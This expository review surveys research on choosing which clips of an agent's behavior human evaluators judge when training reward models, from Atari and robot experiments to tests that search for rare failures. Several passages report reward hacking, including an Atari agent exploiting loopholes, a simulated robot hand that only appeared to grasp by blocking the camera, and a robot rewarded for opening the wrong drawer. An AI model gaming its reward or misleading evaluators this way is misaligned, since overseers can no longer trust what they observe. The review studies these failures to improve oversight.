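In those three games, the new agent found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored highly, which is called reward hacking. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. The thousands of judgments collected during the first agent's training covered the situations that agent got into, but the new agent explored others.

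While judgments continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. They found persistent reward hacking only when the judgments had stopped. Their explanation is that an agent exploiting a loophole does so often, so an evaluator soon sees clips of it and gives judgments that close the loophole. This protects against bad behavior that becomes common, but a harmful action that the agent takes once in 100,000 steps could continue for a long time without appearing in any clip.

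Continuing to collect judgments also cannot correct a goal that the evaluators get wrong. In Pong and Breakout, evaluators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this so well that dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile. In Montezuma's Revenge, evaluators saw the agent's deaths and marked them down, although the game score does not penalize them, and the agent became passive and played badly.

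In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air in any of Ibarz and colleagues' training setups. They replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting more enemies. Comparisons make it hard to learn how large a penalty should be, because an evaluator comparing a 10-point clip with a better one gives the same judgment whether the better clip is worth 11 points or 100.

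Later experiments still stop collecting judgments partway through training. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used disagreement among three reward models to choose clips. Their simulated feedback always stopped at the same episode in a given task, so any behavior the agent learned after that was not judged.

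### Current behavior or a wide range of behavior

If judgments must stay relevant as the agent changes, a program should perhaps choose clips of the agent's current behavior. This would reduce the mismatch that *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes between the comparisons and what the agent is currently learning.

Suppose an agent has trained for a million steps and developed a new way of walking in the last 50,000. If a program samples clips evenly from all of its training, 5 percent will show the new walk. Ibarz and colleagues drew each batch of clips from the latest 100,000 steps, which would raise the share to 50 percent in this example.

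But recent clips of a skilled agent mostly show success. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated how this affects the reward model in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with 2,000 synthetic labels collected in 50 rounds. They varied how long the agent trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million steps in the shortest version and 8 million in the longest. They then froze each reward model and trained new agents on it.

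Longer practice improved the original agent but made the new agents trained on its reward model worse. The researchers ran the procedure ten times for each amount of practice and trained five new agents on every resulting reward model, so the result did not depend on a single lucky run. When they plotted the true reward of the clips, those from an 8-million-step run clustered at the high end, while those from a million-step run covered the whole range more evenly. The researchers suspect that the clips from longer runs include too few examples of the progression from bad running to good. A reward model trained on them can distinguish good running from excellent running but gives poor guidance to an agent that is just starting to learn.

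This is some of the best evidence that narrow coverage does harm, because the number of judgments stayed the same. But it is indirect, since McKinney and colleagues changed the amount of practice, which in turn changed the mix of clips. To isolate the effect of coverage, they would have had to select clips with different mixes of reward from one set of recordings and train on each selection. They also did not see the same deterioration on a simple 10-by-10 grid.

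Another of their experiments shows how a gap in coverage can lead to failure. An agent moves around a grid with two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent learns to stay there, so the clips rarely show the outer room, and the reward model has little data for estimating rewards there. A single reward model sometimes predicted a higher reward for a place outside than for anywhere inside. Some new agents trained on such a model went to that place and earned almost no actual reward, although the original agents had behaved well.

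Averaging five reward models solved this problem, and all the new agents did at least as well as the original ones. Averaging helps because the models make partly different errors, which tend to cancel. Those differences might also have led disagreement sampling to pick clips from the outer room, but only if the agent had gone there often enough to supply them.

These failures matter when developers reuse a reward model to train a different agent, or when the original agent later encounters new situations. Otherwise, developers who want only the original agent can discard the reward model after training and ignore the failures.

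Developers can also widen the range by adding clips that the agent did not produce. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress. They rarely scored, so most pairs showed two clips with no reward, which the simulated evaluator labeled as ties. Ibarz and colleagues added recordings of an expert player. The agent first imitated the expert, and in some runs the software also paired early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and automatically labeled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 comparisons that nobody had to watch, and it improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. It worsened results in Breakout, because the expert had not used the best strategy.

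### Judgments that developers throw away

Some of the judgments people make about clips never affect the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done. The instructions for the Atari games asked contractors to answer "can't tell" as rarely as possible. Neither paper reports how often they gave this answer or what the discarded clips showed.

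Researchers can also drop old judgments from training. Christiano and colleagues trained on only the latest 3,000 judgments in Atari so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a run, the first 2,500 judgments no longer had any direct effect, including all 500 about the untrained agent. If the agent later repeated an early mistake, people would have to see and judge it again. Ibarz and colleagues kept all their judgments.

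The simulated evaluator that skips pairs of poor clips, from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses a threshold that rises as the agent improves:

$$\text{threshold} = 0.1 \times \frac{\text{clip length}}{\text{episode length}} \times \text{agent's average return}$$

So the threshold is a tenth of what an average clip of that length earns. For example, an agent that earns 800 points in a 1,000-step episode earns 40 in an average 50-step clip, so the threshold is 4. When the same agent was earning only 100 points per episode, the threshold was 0.5. A clip of poor behavior that met the threshold early in training may fall below it later.

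This rule removes few failures when failures are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of clips show a robot lying on the ground, all of them fall below the threshold, and the program pairs clips at random. A clip of a fallen robot then has a 5 percent chance of being paired with another one and discarded. Otherwise, it appears beside a better clip and the evaluator rates it lower. If 80 percent of clips show a fallen robot, the evaluator discards 80 percent of those clips. The loss is greatest early in training or on hard tasks, when nearly everything the agent does is bad.

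Skipping comparisons also did not visibly harm the agents' learning. On Quadruped, agents learned better from the evaluator that skipped some comparisons than from one that answered every comparison correctly. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the two groups of agents fell equally often.

### Clips that are hard to tell apart

Disagreement sampling can increase the number of judgments that people get wrong or refuse to give. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, show why. They assume that each reward model estimates a clip's return with a random error of the same typical size. If the true returns of two clips differ by Δ, the variance of the models' predictions is approximately

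$$\mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \text{logistic}(\Delta/t)$$

where t grows with the size of the errors. The variance is greatest when Δ is zero. If the models are typically off by 2 points, it is about 0.13 for two equally good clips and 0.04 for clips that differ by 5 points. A program that looks for high variance therefore tends to pick clips of similar quality, which people find hardest to compare.

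The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. Neither assumption holds in the example of the diving robot, where all three models overrate the dive. Their predictions therefore agree on a large difference between the clips, whatever the real difference is.

Mu and colleagues also had human evaluators watch pairs of 1.5-second clips, 60 pairs for each size of difference in return, and choose the better clip in each pair. The smaller the difference, the less often their choices matched the true rewards. The evaluators were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so untrained people might make more mistakes.

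Their remedy is to have the agent first learn a set of clearly different behaviors, called skills, and then compare clips from different skills. The program scores each pair by

$$(1 + \text{difference in estimated return}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair on which the models agree completely can still score 2 out of a possible 4 if they expect one skill to earn much more than the other. This gives people some chance to correct a confident mistake that pure disagreement sampling would leave alone.

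*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method for stored recordings. The software places clips on a kind of map, with two clips far apart if evaluators could compare them and close together if they could not. It then favors pairs at distances where clear answers are common, and applies disagreement sampling only to the pairs that remain.

Both projects used a simulated evaluator to measure how many of the chosen pairs allowed a clear answer:

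| Project and task | Disagreement sampling | New method |
|---|---|---|
| S-EPOA, running two-legged robot (Cheetah) | 33% | 48% |
| S-EPOA, running two-legged robot (Walker) | 24% | 46% |
| S-EPOA, walking four-legged robot | 36% | 38% |
| S-EPOA, running four-legged robot | 25% | 29% |
| CLARIFY, turning a dial | 32% | 76% |
| CLARIFY, hammering a nail | 13% | 63% |
| CLARIFY, sweeping an object into place | 26% | 69% |
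| CLARIFY, walking two-legged robot | 16% | 47% |

The percentages depend heavily on how each simulated evaluator defines a clear answer. In the S-EPOA experiments, the evaluator compared the total returns of the two full episodes the clips came from, and answered at random if the totals were too close. A real person could easily choose between a stumble and a smooth stretch of running, even if both episodes ended with the same total. In the CLARIFY experiments, the evaluator compared the rewards within the clips, which is closer to what a viewer sees.

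For CLARIFY, the researchers also judged clips of the walking robot themselves, with three runs per method and 100 judgments per run. They could give a preference for 63 percent of the pairs chosen by CLARIFY and 53 percent of those chosen by disagreement. Their preferences matched the true rewards 87 percent of the time for CLARIFY's pairs and 67 percent for the others. Agents trained on these preferences earned an average of 421 points with CLARIFY and 266 with disagreement. With so few runs, the gap between 63 and 53 percent could be chance, but the gains in accuracy and final score were larger.

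These results seem to conflict with the success of disagreement sampling on Quadruped, but the experiments treated pairs of similar clips differently. One simulated evaluator used by Lee and colleagues marked these pairs as ties, and the reward model learned from the ties. Disagreement sampling produced more ties than random choice did and still led to better agents. In the S-EPOA experiments, pairs of similar clips received random answers, and in the CLARIFY experiments they received none. How well disagreement sampling works therefore depends partly on whether evaluators can answer "about the same" and whether the developers keep that answer.

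### Whether clear comparisons leave out borderline behavior

Suppose a robot walks upright in one clip, staggers in a second and falls in a third, and the clips are worth 10, 6 and 2 points. If evaluators can only compare clips that differ by at least 5 points, they can judge the walking clip against the falling clip, but they can't judge the staggering clip against either. Developers who keep only clear comparisons would then have no judgments about staggering, although people may have watched that clip several times.

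The staggering clip would return to the data if the program paired it with a more extreme clip, such as a perfect run worth 12 points. Borderline behavior can therefore stay in the data despite a preference for clear comparisons, as long as the other clips are varied enough. But that preference removes the comparisons that would show exactly where acceptable behavior ends, such as one between a slight stagger and a slow shuffle.

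One CLARIFY experiment suggests that favoring clarity too strongly lowers the success rate. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs of clips most likely to be clear, the rate fell from 77.5 to 61 percent on the dial task and from 68 to 49 percent on the sweeping task. They think the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. They did not check whether the clips left out included near-failures, so the missing variety could be of any kind.

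None of these comparisons of selection rules reports how many of the chosen clips showed a failure. The plot of clip rewards by McKinney and colleagues comes closest, but it shows the effect of longer practice, and its pairs were all chosen at random. Mu and colleagues avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recorded runs, because agents trained on it can do well even when the reward model is wrong. On data like that, a selection rule could exclude every failure without lowering the agent's score, so final scores are a poor substitute for counting the failures shown. In a simulation, where software can detect each fall, researchers could count the falls among the candidate clips, the clips shown and the judgments kept.

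## Studies with human viewers: whole episodes, selected excerpts and camera views

People can misjudge an agent when they see an unrepresentative part of its behavior, even if they watch carefully. Researchers have studied this by showing people different excerpts of the same agents' behavior and asking which agent is better, or when they would take control from an agent. Most of these studies did not train an agent on the answers, so they measure what viewers conclude but not how those conclusions would change the agent.

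### Choosing excerpts by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to spare people hours of uneventful footage, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Their algorithm picks excerpts around the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. It defines the importance of a state s as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here Q^π(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then continues in its usual way. A state's importance is the gap between the estimates for the best and worst actions. If an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man estimates that it will collect 900 more points after turning away from a ghost and 100 after running into it, the state has an importance of 800. In an empty corridor, where it estimates 900 points in one direction and 890 in the other, the importance is 10.

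In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games and built a summary of five excerpts:

1. It calculates the importance of each state as the agent plays.
2. It adds states to the summary until there are five. After that, a new state has to be more important than the least important one in the summary, which it replaces.
3. For each chosen state, it saves an excerpt of 40 steps that ends ten steps after that state.
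4. It then ignores the next 50 states so that excerpts don't overlap.

Viewers therefore see how the agent got into a situation and what happened right after, but not consequences that take more than ten steps to appear.

The five most important moments may look alike, for example five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new one is more important. A less important moment can therefore stay in the summary if it differs from the others.

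### What viewers concluded

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent would play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random excerpts, and excerpts from the start of play, which resemble what people see if they watch until they run out of time.

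The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening excerpts, and 2.4 times as high as with random excerpts. (Multiplying the odds by 12 would raise a success rate of 20 percent to 75 percent.) The opening excerpts were especially misleading when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir think this happened because the best agent took more risks early in the game, and viewers expected those risks to end badly.

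A second experiment with 48 people compared the two versions of the algorithm. For the two weaker agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Viewers often explained their choice by mentioning an excerpt in which a ghost ate the weakest agent. The two versions did not differ significantly for the easier pairs.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When the 40 people in the first experiment compared the two stronger agents, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random excerpts but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

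A summary made of selected excerpts doesn't show how often something happens. If one of five excerpts shows a death, the agent may die in every game or in one game out of 50. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should include how likely each situation is.

Other researchers have varied what goes into a summary. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes methods that pick the excerpts from which a viewer could best work out the agent's behavior. It adds that the right excerpts depend on how viewers reason, since some may infer the agent's goals while others extrapolate from similar situations. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares summaries containing one kind of highlight with summaries that mix several kinds and with one unbroken sequence. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common point of comparison, for example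 in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries.

### Dangers that the agent does not recognize

Because HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's estimates, it can miss dangers the agent misjudges. An agent that has not learned to avoid ghosts might expect 900 points for running toward one and 890 for running away. The importance is then 10, the same as in the empty corridor, so the algorithm will select other moments first, even if the agent dies this way in every game. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognize the states that people consider important. They propose combining several agents' estimates but do not test this.

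Some failures still appear in the summary. An agent can correctly estimate that a ghost is dangerous and get caught anyway, or it can die by chance during an excerpt chosen for another reason. The death that viewers mentioned came from the weakest of the three agents, so the summary can include failures even when an agent is poorly trained.

If a summary does omit a danger, viewers might still notice the gap. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested this. They call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

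$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions and t is a threshold that the researchers choose.

In the first experiment, 72 people in six groups judged agents that play Pong. One group was told only that the agent wins 95 percent of the time. The other groups saw sets of states that the agent supposedly considered critical. The researchers had put these sets together by hand. One set was correct. Another left out the states in which the paddle must move up immediately to reach the ball, which implied that the agent would probably miss such balls. A third showed the agent choosing a wrong action.

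The wrong action sharply reduced people's trust and their willingness to use the agent, but the missing states did not significantly reduce either. People who saw an incomplete set tended to take control more often in critical moments, although this could have been chance. Each group had only about a dozen members, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. The result is still a reason to be cautious about summaries that depend on an agent's own estimates, since viewers reacted much more strongly to a visible mistake than to a missing situation.

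The second experiment compared excerpts with continuous viewing. Sixty people judged two driving agents with similar crash rates: one crashed once per 700 steps, the other once per 640. The worse agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw ten critical states per agent, chosen to differ from one another. A second group watched each agent drive for one minute, and a third saw random states.

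Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse agent than from the better one. But they also took control from both agents less often than the other two groups did. Seeing critical states helped people tell the agents apart, but it also made them more willing to rely on an agent with known weaknesses.

### Excerpts in which two agents differ

A second agent can help expose a danger that the first does not recognize. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, let one agent play while their program checks at every step what another agent would do. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds. It then ranks the disagreements by

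$$\text{importance} = \big|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\big|$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the states in which the two agents end up. V adds together both agents' estimates of how good a state is, after putting them on the same scale. In the game Frogger, for example, one agent might move its frog into the path of a car that it fails to perceive, while the other waits. The second agent's low estimate for the frog in the road can then push this moment up the ranking. Viewers see both continuations on the screen at once.

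Amitai and Amir compared summaries showing where two agents disagree with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent. They tested 74 people with three Frogger agents, which scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points on average. The middle agent was less able to perceive approaching cars. In all three pairings, people who saw the disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw the separate summaries. Viewers of the separate summaries often thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to a single excerpt in which its frog leaps back and forth between logs. That harmless moment may have outweighed the agent's much higher average score.

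In another experiment, 45 people judged which traits distinguished agents driving on a highway. Disagreements gave a significant advantage in only one comparison, mostly because an agent trained to keep its distance from other cars happened to appear only in the bottom lane in its HIGHLIGHTS excerpts, which made it look like an agent trained to prefer that lane.

This method can't find a mistake that both agents make. If both frogs jump in front of the same car, there is no disagreement to show. Disagreement sampling has the same limitation when all the reward models make the same error.

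### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Well-chosen excerpts don't help if the camera doesn't capture what matters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

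This is a practical example of the partial views that Lang and colleagues analyze in theory. The evaluators compared video clips, but a recording of the whole episode from the same angle would still have hidden the gap between the hand and the object. A second camera could have revealed the gap, as could a task that required the robot to lift the object and carry it away.

### Judging whole episodes

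Researchers who work with physical robots often have people judge entire runs. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), an evaluator moves through the video of an episode and draws a curve that rises as the robot makes progress toward its goal and falls when that progress is reversed. The researchers call this reward sketching. A green band at the top is reserved for moments when the task is complete. Episodes lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps, unless the robot had to stop early for safety.

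A sketch covers every moment of an episode, but people sketched only a small share of the episodes. For stacking one block on another, the most heavily annotated task, they sketched 1,201 of about 37,900 episodes, or 3.2 percent. For lifting a cloth, the share was 1.6 percent. The reward model then scored the rest.

People first sketched randomly chosen human demonstrations, in which a person steered the robot. About 15 percent of the demonstrations in the collection ended without completing the task. Later sketches mostly showed trained agents. Early agents often exploited "delusions", meaning undesired behaviors to which the reward model gave high scores. When the researchers saw a delusion, they had people sketch several of the episodes that contained it, then retrained the reward model and the agent. They usually repeated this two or three times per task. The correction depends on someone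 noticing the behavior when the robot runs.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) showed evaluators recordings of five-minute episodes in a simulated 3D house, where a person asks an agent to do things such as put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Evaluators watched from the agent's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regress, making 14 marks per episode on average.

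The researchers turned the marks into comparisons between earlier and later moments of the same episode:

$$P(\text{later moment is better}) = \text{logistic}\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big)$$

t is the earlier moment, t′ is the later one, and U estimates how well things are going at a given moment, based on everything up to then. If all the marks between the two moments are positive, the later moment counts as better, and if all are negative, it counts as worse. The software ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them, so it never learns directly from a comparison that spans a mistake and its correction, though it does learn from shorter stretches on either side.

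Abramson and colleagues warn that people watching a whole episode may still judge it moment by moment. If they miss the importance of an intermediate step, the agent can become shortsighted. It might avoid an action that people have often marked as regress, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent may have to take a bad tower apart before it can build a taller one. Evaluators also see only the agent's view, so they can't see what happens behind it.

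### People who watch the robot in person

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities run robot arms themselves. An evaluator arranges a scene, invents a task and runs two control programs one after the other from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which is which. Each run continues until the robot completes the task or time runs out. The evaluator then gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

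Evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven programs on one task. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five programs on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking based on the comparisons alone was closer to the full results than a ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough to produce an accurate ranking.

Evaluators regularly gave both runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more quickly or confidently. An outcome score alone would have missed this difference. The progress score also measures the most progress the robot made at any point, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off could keep a high score. Only the preference or the written explanation could then show the setback.

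These evaluators don't see everything the programs do. Before a program joins the pool, a specially trained person runs it in a few test scenes, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. Programs that fail this check don't go to the other evaluators. The check is sensible for safety, but it means the published comparisons can't show how often newly submitted programs behave dangerously. Evaluators also choose the tasks, so they don't see how programs behave in situations nobody thinks to set up.

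### Cost, fatigue and agreement

The table compares the amount of viewing in these three projects.

| Project | What people watched | What they recorded | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues | 20-second robot runs | A progress curve | 894, 1,201 and 585 sketched episodes for three tasks |
| Abramson and colleagues | Five-minute recordings | Marks of progress and regress | 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes |
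| Atreya and colleagues | Pairs of full runs, in person | Scores, a preference and an explanation | 612 comparisons |

Sketching is fast because the evaluator doesn't have to watch at normal speed. One person could annotate hundreds of frames per minute, so a 200-frame episode takes roughly a minute or less. Abramson and colleagues had people mark recordings totaling about 30,000 hours, while Christiano and colleagues used five hours of footage for each Atari run. For a simple skill, short clips take far less of a person's time. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the agent practiced for about 70 hours.

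Cabi and colleagues found that people largely agreed about which moments of an episode were better than others, but often used the scale differently. One person's curve might peak at 0.6 and another's at 0.9. The team therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of moments within each episode. Abramson and colleagues had an average of only 1.2 people mark each episode, so agreement can't be checked for most episodes.

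A common argument for excerpts is that long recordings tire viewers. Amir and Amir point out that people reviewing long recordings may stop paying attention or give up, and miss important moments, but their experiments did not measure this. The driving study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of excerpts and continuous viewing. It measured how well people judged the agents but did not measure fatigue, and its continuous recordings lasted only a minute.

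### Failures in the data for robot reward models

Since human viewing is expensive, developers increasingly train general reward models that score a video of any robot against a written instruction. Whether these models recognize failures depends partly on the recordings they learn from. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found that most large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. They used one such collection, Open X-Embodiment, and created failures from its videos in two ways:

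- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.
- **Cutting the video short.** A successful run that stops halfway becomes an incomplete one.

They also added runs from RoboArena, which include real failures scored by humans. The table shows their smaller model's average error on a five-point progress scale.

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena runs |
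|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures greatly improved the overall result but made almost no difference on the RoboArena runs. Much of the rest of the test contains artificial failures made by the same methods, so the overall gain may overstate how much they help with real failures. Every artificial failure also starts from a video in which the robot did its original job properly, so neither method can produce an example of a robot dropping a glass or hitting a table.

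*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes many more real failures in a collection of over a million recordings. Developers usually discard failed runs because it is hard to say how much progress the robot has made at each moment. *Robometer* avoids this problem by pairing a failed run with a successful one for the same instruction and automatically labeling the success as better. The collection consists of expert robot runs, videos of people, simulations and failed runs. It has no separate category for runs that an operator aborted, so a near-collision and a harmless miss can count as the same kind of failure.

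Liang and colleagues also train the model on only eight frames from each video, partly so that it can't judge a video's quality by its length. Spread over a 20-second run, the frames would be almost three seconds apart, so a brief slip could fall between two of them.

Including failures does not guarantee that the model recognizes every kind. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Robometer on a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. The model scored a successful run higher than a failed one 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the robot had opened the wrong drawer, barely better than chance. In most failed runs the robot hardly moved any drawer, and these easily recognized failures raised the overall figure.

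Luo and colleagues then trained the robot's control program with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Actual task completion | 31% | 16% | 10% |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 11% |

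"Wrong drawer" counts only runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed to open the correct one. With Robometer's scores, successes and wrong-drawer runs both became more common, because both scored much higher than runs in which the robot achieved little. Developers who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise by ten points and might have missed that the robot was also opening the wrong drawer more often.

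For the last row, the researchers scored each run on images altered to show every object not named in the instruction in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. This fix required no new human judgments, but the researchers had to know which kind of failure to look for.

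## Tests that search for rare failures

Developers can correct a failure that nobody anticipated only after someone sees it. Random clips will probably not show a rare failure, so several research groups have built tests that deliberately look for failures.

### The odds of missing a failure

If a failure appears in a fraction p of all clips, the chance that N independent random clips all miss it is

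$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a failure is visible in one clip in 10,000, there is an 87 percent chance that it appears in none of the 1,400 clips that people compared for each of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, and a 33 percent chance that it appears in none of the 11,000 clips from an Atari run. Evaluators would have to watch about 30,000 clips for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

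When N clips show no failure, the same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. Setting the chance of a miss to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/N. After 1,400 clips without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure appears in fewer than about one clip in 470.

Real samples are usually worse than this. Overlapping clips from one episode are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent clips. If the sampling code rarely shows an episode's last step, p can also be far lower than the share of episodes that fail, because p is a share of clips.

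### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. By the 3/N rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be confident that its car is worth deploying. They propose spending the test budget on the situations most likely to cause trouble:

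1. While the agent trains, a program records the starting conditions of each episode, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed.
2. The program fits a failure predictor to these records. The predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
3. To test the finished agent, the program draws 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions and picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
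4. It runs the agent from there. If the agent succeeds, the program goes back to step 3.

The finished agent's own record would be of little use for step 2 because it fails so rarely. One test agent, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes and had trained for fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions fell much more often, and the starting poses that were hard for them tended to be hard for the finished agent too.

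The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure, for the median of five agents.

| Way of choosing episodes | Driving: car hits a wall | Humanoid: robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying starts that led to failure in training | No better than random | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

Random testing of the humanoid would take 77 hours on average to find one fall. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable. The last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not rise steadily with training.

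A person could watch 33 episodes, so developers could use such a search to find clips for human evaluators. But the predictor learned from 200,000 labeled humanoid episodes, which the simulator labeled automatically by checking the height of the robot's head. Labeling that many by hand would be impractical if recognizing the failure took human judgment. The method also depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If a robot trips only at a speed that earlier versions never reached, the predictor would have no examples of that failure to learn from.

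### Judging behavior before it happens

A real car would have to crash before anyone could judge a recording of the crash. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking for judgments of behavior that a program has made up. Their method, ReQueST, trains a model of the environment on recordings, so that the model can predict what would follow from any action. The program then uses this model to compose a sequence of behavior τ:

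$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_\tau \big[\, J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau) \,\big]$$

J measures how useful a judgment of the sequence would be, p(τ) is the sequence's probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The evaluator labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the software retrains the reward model. This repeats until the evaluator is satisfied with what the reward model favors. The agent acts in the real environment only after that.

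Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces its own kind of sequence:

| J is high when | Purpose | Typical sequence in a car racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Several reward models disagree | Get answers the models can't predict | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward is high | Expose bad behavior that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
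| Predicted reward is low | Collect examples of unsafe behavior | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| The sequence differs from those already judged | Widen the range of behavior | The car stands still |

Searching for behavior with high predicted reward can catch a mistake that disagreement sampling would miss because all the reward models share it, such as overrating a robot's dive. In a navigation task, the reward model at first wrongly predicted a higher reward for moving past the goal than for reaching it. The program therefore composed sequences that went past the goal, and the evaluator's labels corrected the error before any agent could exploit it.

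Reddy and colleagues also left out each version of J in turn. In car racing, leaving out the low-reward sequences hurt performance most, because unsafe states are rare unless the program searches for them. This is fairly direct evidence that a lack of unsafe examples can make the trained agent perform worse. However, the evaluators were simulated, and each result comes from three runs.

The result was more extreme in the navigation task, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent starts far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Reward models trained on the agent's ordinary runs detected none of the unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75 percent of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected all of them and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce such a gap, and let the program select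 any position on the map for evaluation, including ones the agent could not have reached in one step. When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST, which can use the evaluator's time on situations the agent will never meet, did no better than training on ordinary runs and sometimes did worse.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with real people. Its agent collects apples in a 3D arena, and in one version it can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors, who were told not to fall, explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to make recordings for the environment model. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing reward sketches for 700 generated videos, using the same kind of curves that Cabi and colleagues used for robots. 500 of the videos showed random movements, and 200 showed behavior optimized for high or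 low predicted reward.

| | Standard agent, trained on the true score | ReQueST agent |
|---|---|---|
| Falls during training | More than 900 | 3 to 20 times fewer |
| Apples eaten, out of three | 3 | 2 |

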